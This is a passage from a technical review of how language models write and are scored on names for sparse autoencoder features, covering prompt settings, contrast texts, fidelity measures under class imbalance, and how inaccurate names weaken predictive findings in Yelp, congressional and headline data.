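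The abstracts that activate a feature most strongly can cover different subjects. O'Neill and colleagues list the top three for their feature for periodicity in astronomical data. One is about measurements of decay rates, another about active galactic nuclei and the third about an X-ray burster. They have little in common except the analysis of variation over time, so a language model given all three has a good chance of naming the general concept.

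### Choosing how specific the names are

Movva and colleagues drew the strongly active texts from the top tenth for Yelp and Congress, the top fifth for the Wikipedia articles and headlines, and the top half for the congressional bills. They describe this as a judgement call because the right level of specificity depends on what the analyst needs, and they compare it to choosing the minimum cluster size in a topic model.

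The range for the Wikipedia articles was chosen so that the names would be about as specific as the topics the method was supposed to recover. The recovery scores on those articles therefore benefit from some prior knowledge of the topics. An analyst exploring a new collection has no reference topics to match and will have to read some names and adjust the range.

Sampling closer to the top changes only a feature's name and can give a broad feature a narrow name. A larger dictionary makes the features themselves narrower, so it is probably the better choice for someone who wants more specific concepts, if there are enough texts. Sampling further from the top is better when the features are right but their names are too narrow.

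By default, Movva and colleagues' software instead shows the model the ten most strongly active texts and ten random inactive ones. They chose this for simplicity, and suggest sampling from the top tenth or fifth if the names are too specific.

### What the contrast texts rule out

Movva and colleagues prefer weakly active texts as contrasts because these can rule out names that are too broad. Suppose a feature is active on reviews that dispute a bill. Ten random inactive reviews will include plenty of praise and few serious complaints, so "complains about the restaurant" may separate the two groups. Weakly active reviews are more likely to contain related complaints, for instance about high prices or an unhelpful manager. If they do, the broad name no longer separates the groups, and the model has to find a more precise one.

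The drawback is that a review that weakly activates the neuron may well mention a disputed bill in passing, but the prompt wrongly presents it as a text that does not activate the neuron. The model may then choose a name that is too narrow, such as "describes a billing dispute at length", because that distinguishes the two groups it was given.

On Yelp, Movva and colleagues compared their procedure with the other common choice, which contrasts the strongest texts with random ones. F1 did not change significantly, but the names from the strongest and random texts were more specific, with higher precision and lower recall. Movva and colleagues attribute this to the strongest texts, which tend to share a more specific property. Weakly active contrasts are supposed to improve precision, but the comparison changed both groups of texts at once, so the effect of the contrast texts alone remains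 unknown.

Paulo and colleagues point out another weakness of random inactive texts for features of single tokens. A handful of random passages seldom contains a given word, so one cannot use them to tell whether a feature responds to the word everywhere or only in certain contexts. Paulo and colleagues suggest testing names on passages that activate a different feature with a similar direction. For restaurant reviews, one could test a name for rude waiters on reviews that activate a feature for slow waiters.

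### Tests of the settings

To choose their settings, Movva and colleagues named each of the 100 most predictive Yelp features with two versions of the procedure and compared the F1 scores feature by feature. The standard version used three candidate names, twenty texts per prompt and a temperature of 0.7.

| Variation on the standard version | Change in average F1 | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
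| One candidate | −0.04 | yes |
| Five candidates | +0.01 | yes |
| Ten texts per prompt | −0.03 | not stated |
| Fifty texts per prompt | no effect | no |
| One list of texts sorted by activation, with the values shown | −0.06 | yes |
| Chain-of-thought (step-by-step reasoning before the answer) | −0.03 | no |
| Temperature of 0 or 1 | −0.01 | no |

The small gain from using five candidates instead of three is about as expected. If candidates' scores are normally distributed, the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five averages 1.16. Going from three to five should therefore add a bit more than a third of what going from one to three adds, or about 0.015. Part of either gain may be luck, since the winning candidate may suit the 200 texts used for scoring better than it suits others.

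The largest loss came from replacing the two groups with a single sorted list. Perhaps the model then has to work out where in the list the concept stops applying, which the two groups already show. Activation values can improve names in other formats. When Paulo and colleagues marked the active tokens in each passage, also listing those tokens' activations gave slightly better names. But their values were for individual tokens, while a text embedding's feature has only one value for an entire review.

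Chain-of-thought lowered the average by more than the extra candidates raised it, but its effect was not significant. It must have helped some features and hurt others, and sometimes the model returned no name. Paulo and colleagues also found no significant benefit from chain-of-thought with Llama 3.1 70B.

All the Yelp tests used GPT-4o, and Movva and colleagues thought models built for reasoning might do better with chain-of-thought. Their current software uses GPT-5.2 to write names and GPT-5-mini to annotate texts. The best settings for these models may differ.

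Some evidence suggests that the choice of model matters less than the texts it is given. Paulo and colleagues found that names by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than names by Llama 3.1 70B, and that both scored similarly to names written by a person. O'Neill and colleagues tested 50 astrophysics features and got similar scores whether GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the names. But GPT-3.5 also did the scoring, and a weak scorer may not give a better name a higher score.

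A more recent study compared the two influences directly. For about 250 features from SAEs trained on each of two language models, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured how far each feature kept its score. Their measure was the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features),

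which is near 1 if features keep their scores and near 0 if the scores are reshuffled. When a language model had to tell active passages from inactive ones by the name, the ICC was 0.75 and 0.85 for the two models after a change of naming model, but only 0.18 and 0.07 after a new random draw of examples. The names themselves stayed similar in meaning, so much of the instability may come from the scoring. Either way, one draw is a poor basis for deciding which features have the best names.

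### Leaving out the scoring

The cheapest method is to have the language model write one name per feature and to use that name without checking it. Movva and colleagues tried this on the congressional speeches. On held-out texts, 14 of 20 hypotheses were significant, compared with 15 under the full procedure, and the AUC was 0.70 in both cases. The cost fell from $1.29 to $0.15 and the running time from 18 minutes to 8.

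A difference of one hypothesis in a single run could easily be chance. But better names also had little room to improve the results on the speeches, because the names predicted party about as well as the features' activations did. Movva and colleagues expect similarly modest differences elsewhere but did not test the other collections.

The software now writes only one candidate name for each feature by default. Scoring that candidate can't improve the name, but it helps the analyst spot names that fit badly. For the 20 features in the Yelp example, scoring the names costs $0.19 and writing them costs $0.15.

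Choosing the best of several candidates also wastes information, because it uses only each candidate's total score and ignores which texts the candidate got wrong. *NeuronScope* instead revises a description repeatedly, using feedback from the activations. For the Napoleon feature, a model that saw the strongly active articles about other leaders could broaden its first description, whereas a new description generated independently might repeat the mistake.

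### Other prompts

O'Neill and colleagues give their Interpreter, GPT-4o, the five abstracts that activate a feature most strongly, with their activation values, and some random abstracts that don't activate it. They prompt the model to list every topic, method or theme that the active abstracts share, giving more weight to those prominent in the strongest ones, and then to cross out whatever also occurs in the inactive abstracts. Finally, it has to decide which remaining concept fits best and at what level of detail, and sum it up in one to eight words.

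A model shown five top abstracts with random contrasts seems likely to choose overly narrow names. The prompt counteracts this by telling the model to apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest concept that fits the evidence. O'Neill and colleagues report that this instruction improved performance significantly. It favours broader names than the retriever rule does. For five abstracts on periodic signals from blazars, Occam's razor might favour "periodicity", while the retriever rule requires the name to mention blazars.

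Jiang and colleagues use ten active and ten inactive phrases, both chosen at random. Random active phrases cover the whole range of activations, so the names are less likely to describe only the strongest cases, but the model may find nothing that the phrases have in common, as with the food feature above. Because their SAE works on tokens, they can mark the exact words on which the feature is active, and they tell the model to consider the words before the marks as well. This marking isn't possible with a whole-text embedding, so the model has to infer which part of a 200-word review made the feature active.

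Jiang and colleagues used features that others had already named. When they compared the outputs of different language models, they used the texts under study to rename the 200 features with the largest differences, because some of the existing names were bad.

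## How often names misdescribe features, and what reduces the error

Names that are too broad reduce precision and names that are too narrow reduce recall, but the measured size of these errors depends heavily on which texts researchers use.

### Ways a name can be wrong

Some names are too broad. Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE features with names written by language models, describes one Qwen3-4b feature as active on English negative contractions with "n't". In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave the model sentences containing "won't" and "don't", and the feature stayed at zero, although it is active on "can't".

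Other names are too narrow. "The concept of a buffer" was such a name, because the feature was also active on the name "Buffy".

A wrong name is harder to notice when it describes a property that often occurs alongside the one the feature detects. Neuronpedia's name for a feature of GPT-OSS-20b refers to land-based contexts such as habitats, ecosystems and animals, but Han and colleagues found that the feature detects the word "terrestrial" or the fragment "restrial". Descriptions of land habitats often use that word, so the strongest examples fit both interpretations. The name would probably work fairly well for a collection of ecology papers, where the topic and the word often coincide, but it would fail for hotel reviews that mention forests and deer without using the word.

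In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) looked for features that are active mainly in one language. A language model named one of their English features for conversational fragments and another for structural elements of formal writing, and neither name mentions English. If all the examples given to the model are in English, with no contrasting texts in other languages, they give little indication that the language matters.

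A single name also fails when a feature has several meanings. One feature of Qwen3-4b is active on "amnesty" and on "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not on "Amsterdam" or "hamster". Han and colleagues' system gave it two descriptions.

### Bad names, unnameable features and annotation errors

Low agreement between a name and a feature doesn't prove that the name is bad. Let *a* be the measured agreement between annotations and the feature's activity, *b* the agreement that an ideal annotator would reach with the same name, and *c* the agreement that an ideal annotator would reach with the best possible name. Then

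1 − a = (b − a) + (c − b) + (1 − c).

The difference b − a is the error due to annotation, c − b is the error due to a bad name, and 1 − c is the error that no name can remove. If a = 0.80, b = 0.88 and c = 0.93, a better name would remove only 0.05 of the total error of 0.20.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* defines b as the highest accuracy that any model and prompt could achieve with a given name. By this definition b is never below a, so the paper treats measured accuracy as a conservative estimate of the name's quality. But annotation errors can also make a name seem more accurate than it is. An annotator that overlooked "won't" and "don't" would match the "can't" feature better than one that applied Neuronpedia's name correctly. The annotator with the highest score therefore does not always interpret the name as a reader would.

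Analysts can observe only *a*, but they can narrow down the cause of a low value. If a second model annotates the same texts and often disagrees with the first, the annotations are unreliable. If several names written from different samples of texts all score badly, the feature may have no single concept, or the samples may share a bias, such as all coming from the top of the activation range. If joining two names with "or", as in "mentions amnesty or Armstrong", fits much better than either name alone, the feature has more than one meaning.

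### How researchers score fidelity

The most common method uses the name as a classifier and compares yes-or-no annotations with the feature's activity. O'Neill and colleagues instead asked for a confidence score between −1 and +1 and correlated it with whether the feature was active.

Another measure is generative accuracy. A language model writes sentences from the name alone, and the score is the share that activate the feature strongly. Han and colleagues count a sentence as a success if it reaches half the highest activation among the feature's ten strongest examples. This test catches names that are too broad, because some sentences will fail to activate the feature. But a name that is too narrow can get a perfect score. For example, sentences about protective buffers would activate the buffer feature, and the test would never include one about Buffy.

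Classifier scores for feature names usually come from samples with equal numbers of active and inactive texts. Such samples overstate how often texts that fit a name activate its feature, especially when the feature is rare. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of texts, and its name fits 80% of the active texts and 5% of the inactive ones. Among texts that fit the name, the feature would be active on about 94% in a balanced sample but only about 14% in the full collection.

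| | 100 active and 100 inactive texts | Whole collection of 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Active texts that fit the name | 80 | 80 |
| Active texts that do not fit | 20 | 20 |
| Inactive texts that fit the name | 5 | 495 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.24 |

The name has the same error rates in both columns. In the whole collection, however, inactive texts outnumber active ones by 99 to 1, so an error rate of 5% among them produces far more false matches than there are true ones. In general, if a share p of all texts activates the feature, and the name fits a share r of the active texts and a share f of the inactive ones,

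precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

F1 = 2pr / (p + pr + (1 − p)f).

With r unchanged, f would have to fall from 5% to 0.2% for the name to reach an F1 of 0.80 in the whole collection. A sample of 100 inactive texts is too small to confirm an f as low as 0.2%. Even if the name fitted none of them, f could plausibly be as high as 3%, which would mean a precision of only 0.21 in the whole collection.

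Analysts can correct for this with little extra work. They know p because the SAE computes activations for every text, and they can estimate r and f from separate samples and put all three into the formulas. They may already have the annotations from testing the hypotheses on held-out texts. If a feature is active on 1% of 2,000 held-out reviews, the 20 or so active reviews will give only a rough estimate of recall, but the 1,980 inactive ones will give a good estimate of f.

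Plain accuracy on an unbalanced sample has the opposite problem. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* mainly scores names by their accuracy on held-out texts from the analyst's own collection, and counts a name as good if it scores above 0.75. The threshold comes from the median accuracy that Paulo and colleagues reported for names written by Claude, but they tested names on equal numbers of active and inactive passages. If a feature is active on 1% of a collection, even a name that fitted no texts would score 0.99, so a threshold of 0.75 rules out almost no names for it. The paper also defines versions of the score based on precision and recall, which would be more informative for such features.

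Scoring a name only on inactive texts and the most strongly active ones would hide its errors on weakly active texts.

### How well names fit features of whole texts

In an early test on text embeddings, O'Neill and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o-mini use each feature's name to judge whether the feature was active on six abstracts, shown one at a time. The feature was active on three of the six. The median correlation between the judgements and the true activity ranged from 0.65 to 0.71 across SAEs for computer science, and from 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy.

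With six abstracts, one confident mistake lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.71, which is about what the typical computer science name scored. The astronomy names did better, but six abstracts are too few to detect a low rate of false matches. A judge using the name in the table above, whose F1 over the whole collection is 0.24, would classify all six correctly 44% of the time (0.8³ × 0.95³). The medians cover thousands of features and are useful for comparing SAEs, but they don't show how many texts in a collection a name would wrongly include.

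Movva and colleagues also tested names on balanced samples, where the best of ten names for each Yelp feature had a median F1 of 0.79. Their negatives were reviews that weakly activated the feature. These are probably harder to tell apart from the positives than random inactive reviews, so their test was stricter in that respect.

### How well names fit features of tokens

The other measurements below are of token-level features from the internal activations of language models. They show what can go wrong with names, but the error rates may differ for text embeddings.

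Andrylie and colleagues searched about two million features of Llama 3.2 1B and found 540 specific to one of 15 languages. One language model named these features, and a second used the names to predict whether new examples would activate each feature. Accuracy was 0.74, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Precision averaged 0.85 and F1 0.70. Recall averaged 0.64, so the second model missed more than a third of the active examples.

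On a balanced sample, a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.64 imply that a name also fits about 11% of the examples where its feature is inactive. If the feature were active on only 1% of texts, the name's precision would fall to about 0.05. The language-specific features are active much more often, since Andrylie and colleagues required each to be active on over 10% of the tokens in its language. But many features of text embeddings are active on 1% of texts or fewer.

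Public feature names sometimes have little evidence behind them. *Follow the Features* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) ranked the features of an SAE for Gemma 3 12B by how strongly and consistently they were active on two datasets of instructions. The same four features ranked highest on both. For three of them, Neuronpedia had no examples of text that activated them, and one of those three also had no name. The fourth was named "numbers after quotes", but in its examples it activated strongly on spaces before numbers and on the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's". Four features are too few to estimate an error rate, and features with such high average activation may be unusually hard to name.

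*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests whether feature names stay accurate when the same content is paraphrased, translated or written in another script. Serbian is useful for this because it is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert between them without changing the words. Karne used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with paraphrases that native speakers checked.

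Karne tested features of Gemma-3-27B that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose Neuronpedia names described content. Karne measured how often these features were inactive on other versions of the sentence.

| Layer of the model | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
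| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

A feature named "Olympic athletes" was active on three versions of a sentence about a Polish skier but not on the Serbian Cyrillic one. In layer 53, features failed to activate on Serbian about four times as often as on reworded English. Karne suggests that the model was trained on too little Serbian, especially in Cyrillic. Serbian accounts for under 0.3% of web pages in a large public crawl, compared with 6% to 7% for Russian and over 40% for English.

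The names may not be to blame. Results were nearly the same whether Claude Sonnet or Gemini Flash Lite wrote the names, and including features whose names described form instead of content made no clear difference. This suggests that the features themselves respond unevenly to the same content, and that the names are misleading because they omit this. Karne's selection also exaggerates the gap between languages, because it required features to be active in English and Russian but not in Serbian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. A more general feature may also have been active where the specific one was not, in which case the model may have lost less of the content than the miss rates suggest.

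Even so, 7% to 15% of cases failed when English sentences were merely reworded. A test on held-out texts can confirm a name only for the kinds of text it includes. A name that fits a feature well on English reviews might fail on Spanish ones, even if the embedding model handles both languages.

### Renaming features on the analyst's own texts

The simplest fix is to ignore published names and write new ones from the texts under study. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* does this for every feature that passes its statistical tests. Claude names each feature from the texts with the highest activations, with the most active tokens marked, and a smaller model scores the name on held-out texts. According to the paper, published names come from a different, often unknown, mixture of texts and may not suit the analyst's collection.

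Jiang and colleagues provide some support for this. They renamed all their features using examples from chatbot conversations and from the Pile, a large and varied text collection, and used the names to search for texts with a given property. The search results improved on datasets that resembled the texts used for renaming. This is indirect evidence of how accurately the names describe the features, because search results also depend on how well the system matches a query to the names.

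A name written for one collection may be wrong for another. Suppose a feature is active on any discussion of consumer demand. In a survey about inflation after the pandemic, its ten strongest texts may all be about people spending money they saved during lockdowns, so a name based on those texts would probably mention lockdown savings. That name would describe the survey well but be too narrow for news articles from the 1990s.

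Small collections also leave few examples for testing names. In one reanalysis of emails that professionals wrote with or without ChatGPT, the paper set aside 20% of the emails for scoring names, about 35, and had 138 left for the main analysis. A feature active on a tenth of the scoring emails would have three or four active examples, too few to measure recall.

The paper recommends a statistical correction when analysts try several names for a feature and report the best score. It notes that the same test also works for names written by people. A name chosen to suit a researcher's favourite theory will score badly if it doesn't match the feature's activity.

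Renaming features matters most to analysts who reuse an SAE that others trained, because analysts who train one on embeddings of their own collection normally take the names from that collection already.

### Testing a name and revising it

A new name based on existing texts can still describe the wrong property if several properties always occur together in those texts. Han and colleagues' system, SAGE, instead writes new texts to test each explanation. GPT-5 follows these steps for each feature.

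1. It reads the ten passages with the highest activations and proposes several explanations, including at least one about what should not activate the feature.
2. It writes a short test text for each explanation.
3. The system runs the text through the language model and the SAE and records the feature's activation.
4. GPT-5 accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or keeps it and tries a different test.
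5. After a final review, it combines the accepted explanations. There can be more than one if the feature has several meanings.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three language models. GPT-5 wrote the names for both methods. Averaged over the twelve layers, generative accuracy was 0.59 with SAGE and 0.30 with Neuronpedia's method. The gain was smaller in predictive accuracy, which is the correlation between a feature's true activations on held-out passages and the activations a language model predicts from its name. It averaged 0.71 with SAGE and 0.64 with Neuronpedia's method, and in one layer the two methods scored the same.

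The large gain in generative accuracy is to be expected, because SAGE improves its explanations by writing texts and checking whether they activate the feature, which is nearly the same as the test. The smaller gain on held-out passages is probably the better guide to how much more accurate the names became, because those passages are a more independent check. With ten features per layer, some of the differences may also be due to chance.

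Some of the resulting descriptions are too technical for a concept vocabulary. The description of the "can't" feature adds remarks about apostrophes, punctuation, line breaks and "occasional spillover", when readers need only "uses the word can't". The method also uses a lot of tokens, about 26,500 per round of testing. Five rounds for each of 20 features would take about 2.7 million.

The same cycle could work for text embeddings if the analyst embeds each test text and runs the SAE on the embedding. But a short invented sentence may have an embedding unlike that of any real review. With a top-k SAE, a feature can also be set to zero only because other features scored higher. Editing a real review would be a fairer test. If a feature is named "complains about rude staff", the analyst could edit a review to describe the waiter as slow instead of rude, leave everything else unchanged, and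 check whether the activation falls.

### Training a naming model on activations

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, use activations to train the model that writes the names. They insert the feature's direction into this model's internal activations while it processes a prompt about what the feature means, rather than giving it example texts to read.

He and colleagues first train the model on existing Neuronpedia names to teach it the basic task. The model then writes several candidate names for each of a new set of features. Another language model writes texts to match each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. They pair the best candidate with a plausible one that scored clearly lower, and train the model to prefer the better name. They then repeat these steps with the improved model.

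The table shows the method's average results over six layers, two in each of three language models. The input score measures how well a name identifies the inputs that activate the feature.

| Source of the names | Generative accuracy | Input score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default (GPT-4o-mini) | 27.4% | 57.3% |
| Neuronpedia with GPT-5 | 40.5% | 70.6% |
| Neuronpedia with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 68.2% |
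| SAEExplainer | 48.6% | 73.5% |

Using a stronger model provides most of the improvement over the default names, without any special training. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Claude adds nearly 16 percentage points of generative accuracy, and SAEExplainer adds fewer than six more. Names by Claude and GPT-5 had slightly higher input scores than SAEExplainer's in one layer of Gemma-2-9b, and were slightly better at describing the feature's effect on the model's output in one layer of Gemma-2-27b.

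Neuronpedia's default name for one Gemma-2-9b feature was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text based on this name, about a button on a web page, did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer's name lists the programming language Dart, its core library, a particular file, the "Zone" class, and the terms "async" and "Future". A text based on that name produced an activation of 135.5, compared with a previous recorded maximum of 80.6. But the text contained nearly all of those terms, so the result does not show which of them mattered, which is a likely weakness of the method.

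The scoring rule counts only the highest activation, so a name that lists many possible triggers scores well if one of them works. Leaving out other kinds of text that activate the feature doesn't lower a name's score. The training should therefore reduce the number of names that are too broad, but it could increase the number that are too narrow.

SAEExplainer would be difficult to use directly on text embeddings. The method, from He and colleagues, inserts each feature's direction into the instruction-tuned version of the model that the SAE was trained on, or a close relative, so that the direction has the right number of entries. OpenAI does not publish the internals of its embedding models, so an analyst has no matching model to insert the directions into. The scoring is easier to adapt. The analyst could write several candidate names, have a language model write reviews to match each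 one, embed the reviews, and see which name's reviews activate the feature most reliably. They could also check each name against a random sample of real reviews that activate the feature, to catch names that are too narrow.

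## What a wrong name does to a predictive claim

If a name fits a different set of texts from its feature, the name's association with the target may be weaker than the feature's, absent or even reversed. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how far apart the two associations can be. They also measured how much prediction declines when names are worse.

### The triangle inequality

Let Z be 1 if the feature is active on a text, meaning that its activation exceeds some threshold, and 0 otherwise. Let Ẑ be 1 if the text contains the named concept, and 0 otherwise. The target Y must lie between 0 and 1, so for star ratings from one to five the analyst subtracts 1 and divides by 4. The absolute separation scores are

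S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|

S(Ẑ) = |E[Y | Ẑ = 1] − E[Y | Ẑ = 0]|,

where E[Y | Z = 1] is the target's average among texts on which the feature is active. Movva and colleagues call their result a triangle inequality:

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ δ, where δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0]).

Precision and recall are defined as before and measured over the whole collection. The denominator is the probability that a text lacks the concept or the probability that the feature is inactive, whichever is smaller. For rare concepts it is close to 1, so δ is roughly 1 minus the lower of precision and recall.

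The proof first compares texts that contain the concept with texts on which the feature is active. Let a be the target's average among texts in both groups, b its average among texts that only fit the name, and c its average among texts that only activate the feature. Then

E[Y | Ẑ = 1] − E[Y | Z = 1] = (precision − recall)a + (1 − precision)b − (1 − recall)c.

All three averages lie between 0 and 1, so the right side is largest when b = 1 and c = 0. If precision is at least as high as recall, the maximum is 1 − recall, reached at a = 1. Otherwise, it is 1 − precision, reached at a = 0. The same bound applies in the negative direction, so the two averages differ by at most 1 − min(precision, recall).

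The second step compares texts that lack the concept with texts on which the feature is inactive. The same disagreements change these averages less because these groups are usually much larger. If q is the denominator of δ, the averages differ by at most (1 − min(precision, recall)) × (1 − q)/q. Adding the limits from both steps gives (1 − min(precision, recall))/q, which is δ.

The proof limits the difference between the signed scores, so if S(Z) is larger than δ, the name's association with the target has the same sign as the feature's. The proof doesn't depend on SAEs, so the result holds for any two yes-or-no properties of a text. For example, it limits how far a concept's separation score can differ from the score an imperfect annotator would produce.

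### Two names for one feature

Suppose a feature is active on 5% of texts and has a separation score of 0.20. If the name has precision and recall of 0.95 each, it also fits 5% of texts, and δ = 0.05/0.95 = 0.053. The name's separation score is then at least 0.147.

With a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8, δ is now 0.20/0.95 = 0.211. This is larger than the feature's own score, so the bound guarantees nothing, even though most people would consider the name good.

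An extreme example shows how such a name could fail completely. In a collection of 10,000 reviews, a feature is active on 500 that complain about hygiene, including all 100 of the collection's one-star reviews. The name "mentions dirty tables or cutlery" fits 400 of the 500, plus 44 reviews on which the feature is inactive. It misses all the one-star reviews, which are about food poisoning. As a predictor of one-star reviews, the feature has a signed score of 0.20, while the name has a score of −0.01.

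Errors are rarely this unlucky. Suppose instead that the name's errors have nothing to do with the target, both among active texts and among inactive ones. Then

S(Ẑ) = S(Z) × |precision − m|,

where m is the share of texts without the named concept on which the feature is active. In the example m is about 0.01, so the name's score would be 0.20 × 0.89 = 0.178.

Under the same assumption, a single concept's R-squared is multiplied by the squared correlation between Z and Ẑ, which for rare concepts is roughly precision × recall. The name above would keep about 71% of the feature's R-squared. Low recall therefore lowers R-squared much more than the separation score. With perfect precision and a recall of 0.5, a name for this feature would keep 97% of the separation score but only about half of the R-squared, because it fits half as many texts as the feature does.

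Movva and colleagues prompt the annotation model to answer "No" when uncertain. This probably raises precision and lowers recall, so it should do less harm to separation scores than to R-squared.

### Real effects and measured fidelity

The table shows the absolute separation scores of the 15 significant hypotheses in each collection, with Yelp ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. The last column assumes that a feature and its name each cover 5% of texts, which makes precision equal to recall. It shows how high precision and recall must be for the bound to guarantee any effect for a feature with the median score.

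| Collection | Range of scores | Median | Precision and recall needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.09 to 0.26 | 0.13 | above 0.88 |
| Congressional speeches | 0.01 to 0.45 | 0.18 | above 0.83 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.28 to 0.63 | 0.56 | above 0.47 |

These scores are for names rather than features, and only for names that passed the test, so they are only a rough guide to the size of the features' effects. Even so, the bound is much more useful for restaurant ratings, where the effects are large, than for clicks on headlines. Some Yelp concepts are far more common than 5%, which shrinks the denominator and raises the requirement.

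Across the 60 features selected in these collections, the names had an average F1 of 0.84. We can't reliably use 0.84 as both precision and recall in the bound, which would give a δ of 0.17. Movva and colleagues scored weakly active texts as negatives, whereas the bound, with a threshold of zero, counts them as active. Their test also leaves out texts with no activation, which make up most of a collection and can supply most of the false matches.

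A name can predict the target much less well than the feature it describes. The name in the earlier example had an F1 of 0.86 on a balanced sample but a precision of 0.14 in the whole collection. If its errors are unrelated to the target, a separation score of 0.20 for the feature becomes about 0.027 for the name. R-squared falls to about a tenth of the feature's value, so the analyst would need roughly ten times as many held-out texts to detect the association.

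An analyst could estimate the right precision and recall by annotating a random sample of held-out texts. But with those annotations and the target values, the analyst can compute the name's separation score directly, without the bound. The bound is mainly useful for showing that searching for predictive features first and naming them afterwards can work if the names are accurate enough.

Even this justification is incomplete, because the method selects features with a regression on their graded activations, not by the separation scores of their yes-or-no versions. Movva and colleagues suspect that similar bounds hold for other measures, such as explained variance, but they did not prove any.

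### Better and worse names for the same features

The experiment with ten candidate names for each of 20 Yelp features directly tests the link between fidelity and prediction. Movva and colleagues put each feature's best candidate (median F1 0.79) in one set and its worst (median F1 0.53) in another. GPT-4o-mini then annotated all 10,000 held-out reviews for every name in both sets.

A regression on the 20 best names had an R-squared of 0.76, compared with 0.61 for the 20 worst. Individually, 17 of the 20 features had a more predictive name in the best set. The average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the 20 comparisons are not fully independent because several Yelp features concern rude or unhelpful staff.

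In the clearest case, a feature's best name was about disputes over billing or refunds, and its worst name was about the restaurant or its management trying to respond to a complaint. The best name had an R-squared of 0.10 with the rating, while the worst had an R-squared of 0.003, which was not significant. This is likely because the worst name is broader and covers both managers who solved a problem and managers who made it worse, which have opposite effects on ratings. An owner who read only the result for the worst name might conclude that responses to complaints hardly matter, and would learn nothing about refunds.

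The comparison between best and worst exaggerates what an analyst can gain, since nobody would choose the worst of ten names. On the congressional speeches, using a single unchecked candidate for each feature had almost no effect on the results. The choice of fidelity measure may also matter little. Movva and colleagues tried selecting names by the R-squared between annotations and activations on 100 top-activating and 100 random texts. The resulting hypotheses did not differ significantly in predictiveness from those selected by F1.

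The worst names still had a joint R-squared of 0.61, perhaps because some features are redundant. If several features detect bad service, a poor name for one of them barely lowers the joint R-squared as long as another name covers the same complaints. Joint prediction can therefore hide serious errors in individual names.

### Where predictive power is lost

Poor names are only one possible reason why a concept vocabulary predicts less well than the original embeddings. To find the cause, Movva and colleagues fitted regressions to four successive representations of the same texts: the embeddings, all SAE activations, the activations of the 20 selected features, and the yes-or-no annotations for their 20 names. The step that lost the most predictive power was different for each collection of texts.

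| Step | Where the main loss occurred | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to all SAE activations | Headlines, 0.08 in AUC | The SAE or the collection is too small |
| All activations to 20 features | Congressional speeches | More than 20 features are needed |
| 20 features to 20 names | Yelp, 0.06 in R-squared | The names, the annotations or the yes-or-no format lose information |

Better names could not recover the main loss on the headlines, because the information was already missing from the SAE's activations. A larger dictionary did not help, so the most promising remedy is more headlines.

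For the speeches, the remedy is to keep more features. When Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses instead of 20, the number of significant ones rose from 15 to 33.

Bad names would produce the Yelp pattern, but it has other possible causes. GPT-4o-mini may have misjudged some reviews, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't record how strongly a feature is active. To separate these causes, an analyst can first convert the 20 activations to yes-or-no values and refit the regression. Any loss at this step comes from the yes-or-no format. The analyst can then annotate a sample of reviews with a stronger model to see how much of the remaining loss comes from GPT-4o-mini's errors.

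Predictive performance on the speeches didn't drop in the naming step, and Movva and colleagues take this as a sign that those names are very accurate. That is plausible, but the numbers alone don't show it, because a name such as "criticizes Republican leadership or policies" would predict a speaker's party whatever its feature detects. Checking whether the names fit their features still requires comparing annotations with activations.

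If the 20 names predict about as well as the embeddings, the analyst may have found most of the predictive information in the embeddings. The texts may still contain predictive concepts that the embedding model does not capture.

### What annotating held-out texts can catch

The final test uses only the names, so it can reject a false claim whatever made it false. Of the 60 hypotheses that Movva and colleagues tested on the three collections, 15 were not significant. The test does not distinguish between three possible reasons for such a failure: the feature's association with the target was a coincidence in the training texts, the name was wrong, or another name in the same regression already covered the concept.

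The test also cannot recover a finding that a bad name has hidden. If the billing feature had the worst name, the analyst would correctly reject the claim about management's responses but would have no indication that refund disputes predict low ratings.

Checking the feature as well as the name on the held-out texts narrows down the cause. This takes very little compute, because the SAE computes activations without calling a language model. The table assumes that the analyst tests each feature and each name separately, so overlap with other concepts has no effect.

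| | Name predicts the target | Name does not predict the target |
|---|---|---|
| Feature predicts the target | The hypothesis holds, and fidelity shows whether the name also describes the feature | The name probably lost the finding, so the feature needs a new name |
| Feature does not predict the target | The hypothesis holds, but the feature does not support it | The original association was probably chance |

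If a name fails its test, its replacement needs to be tested on fresh texts. Otherwise the analyst could keep trying names on the same texts until one passed by luck.

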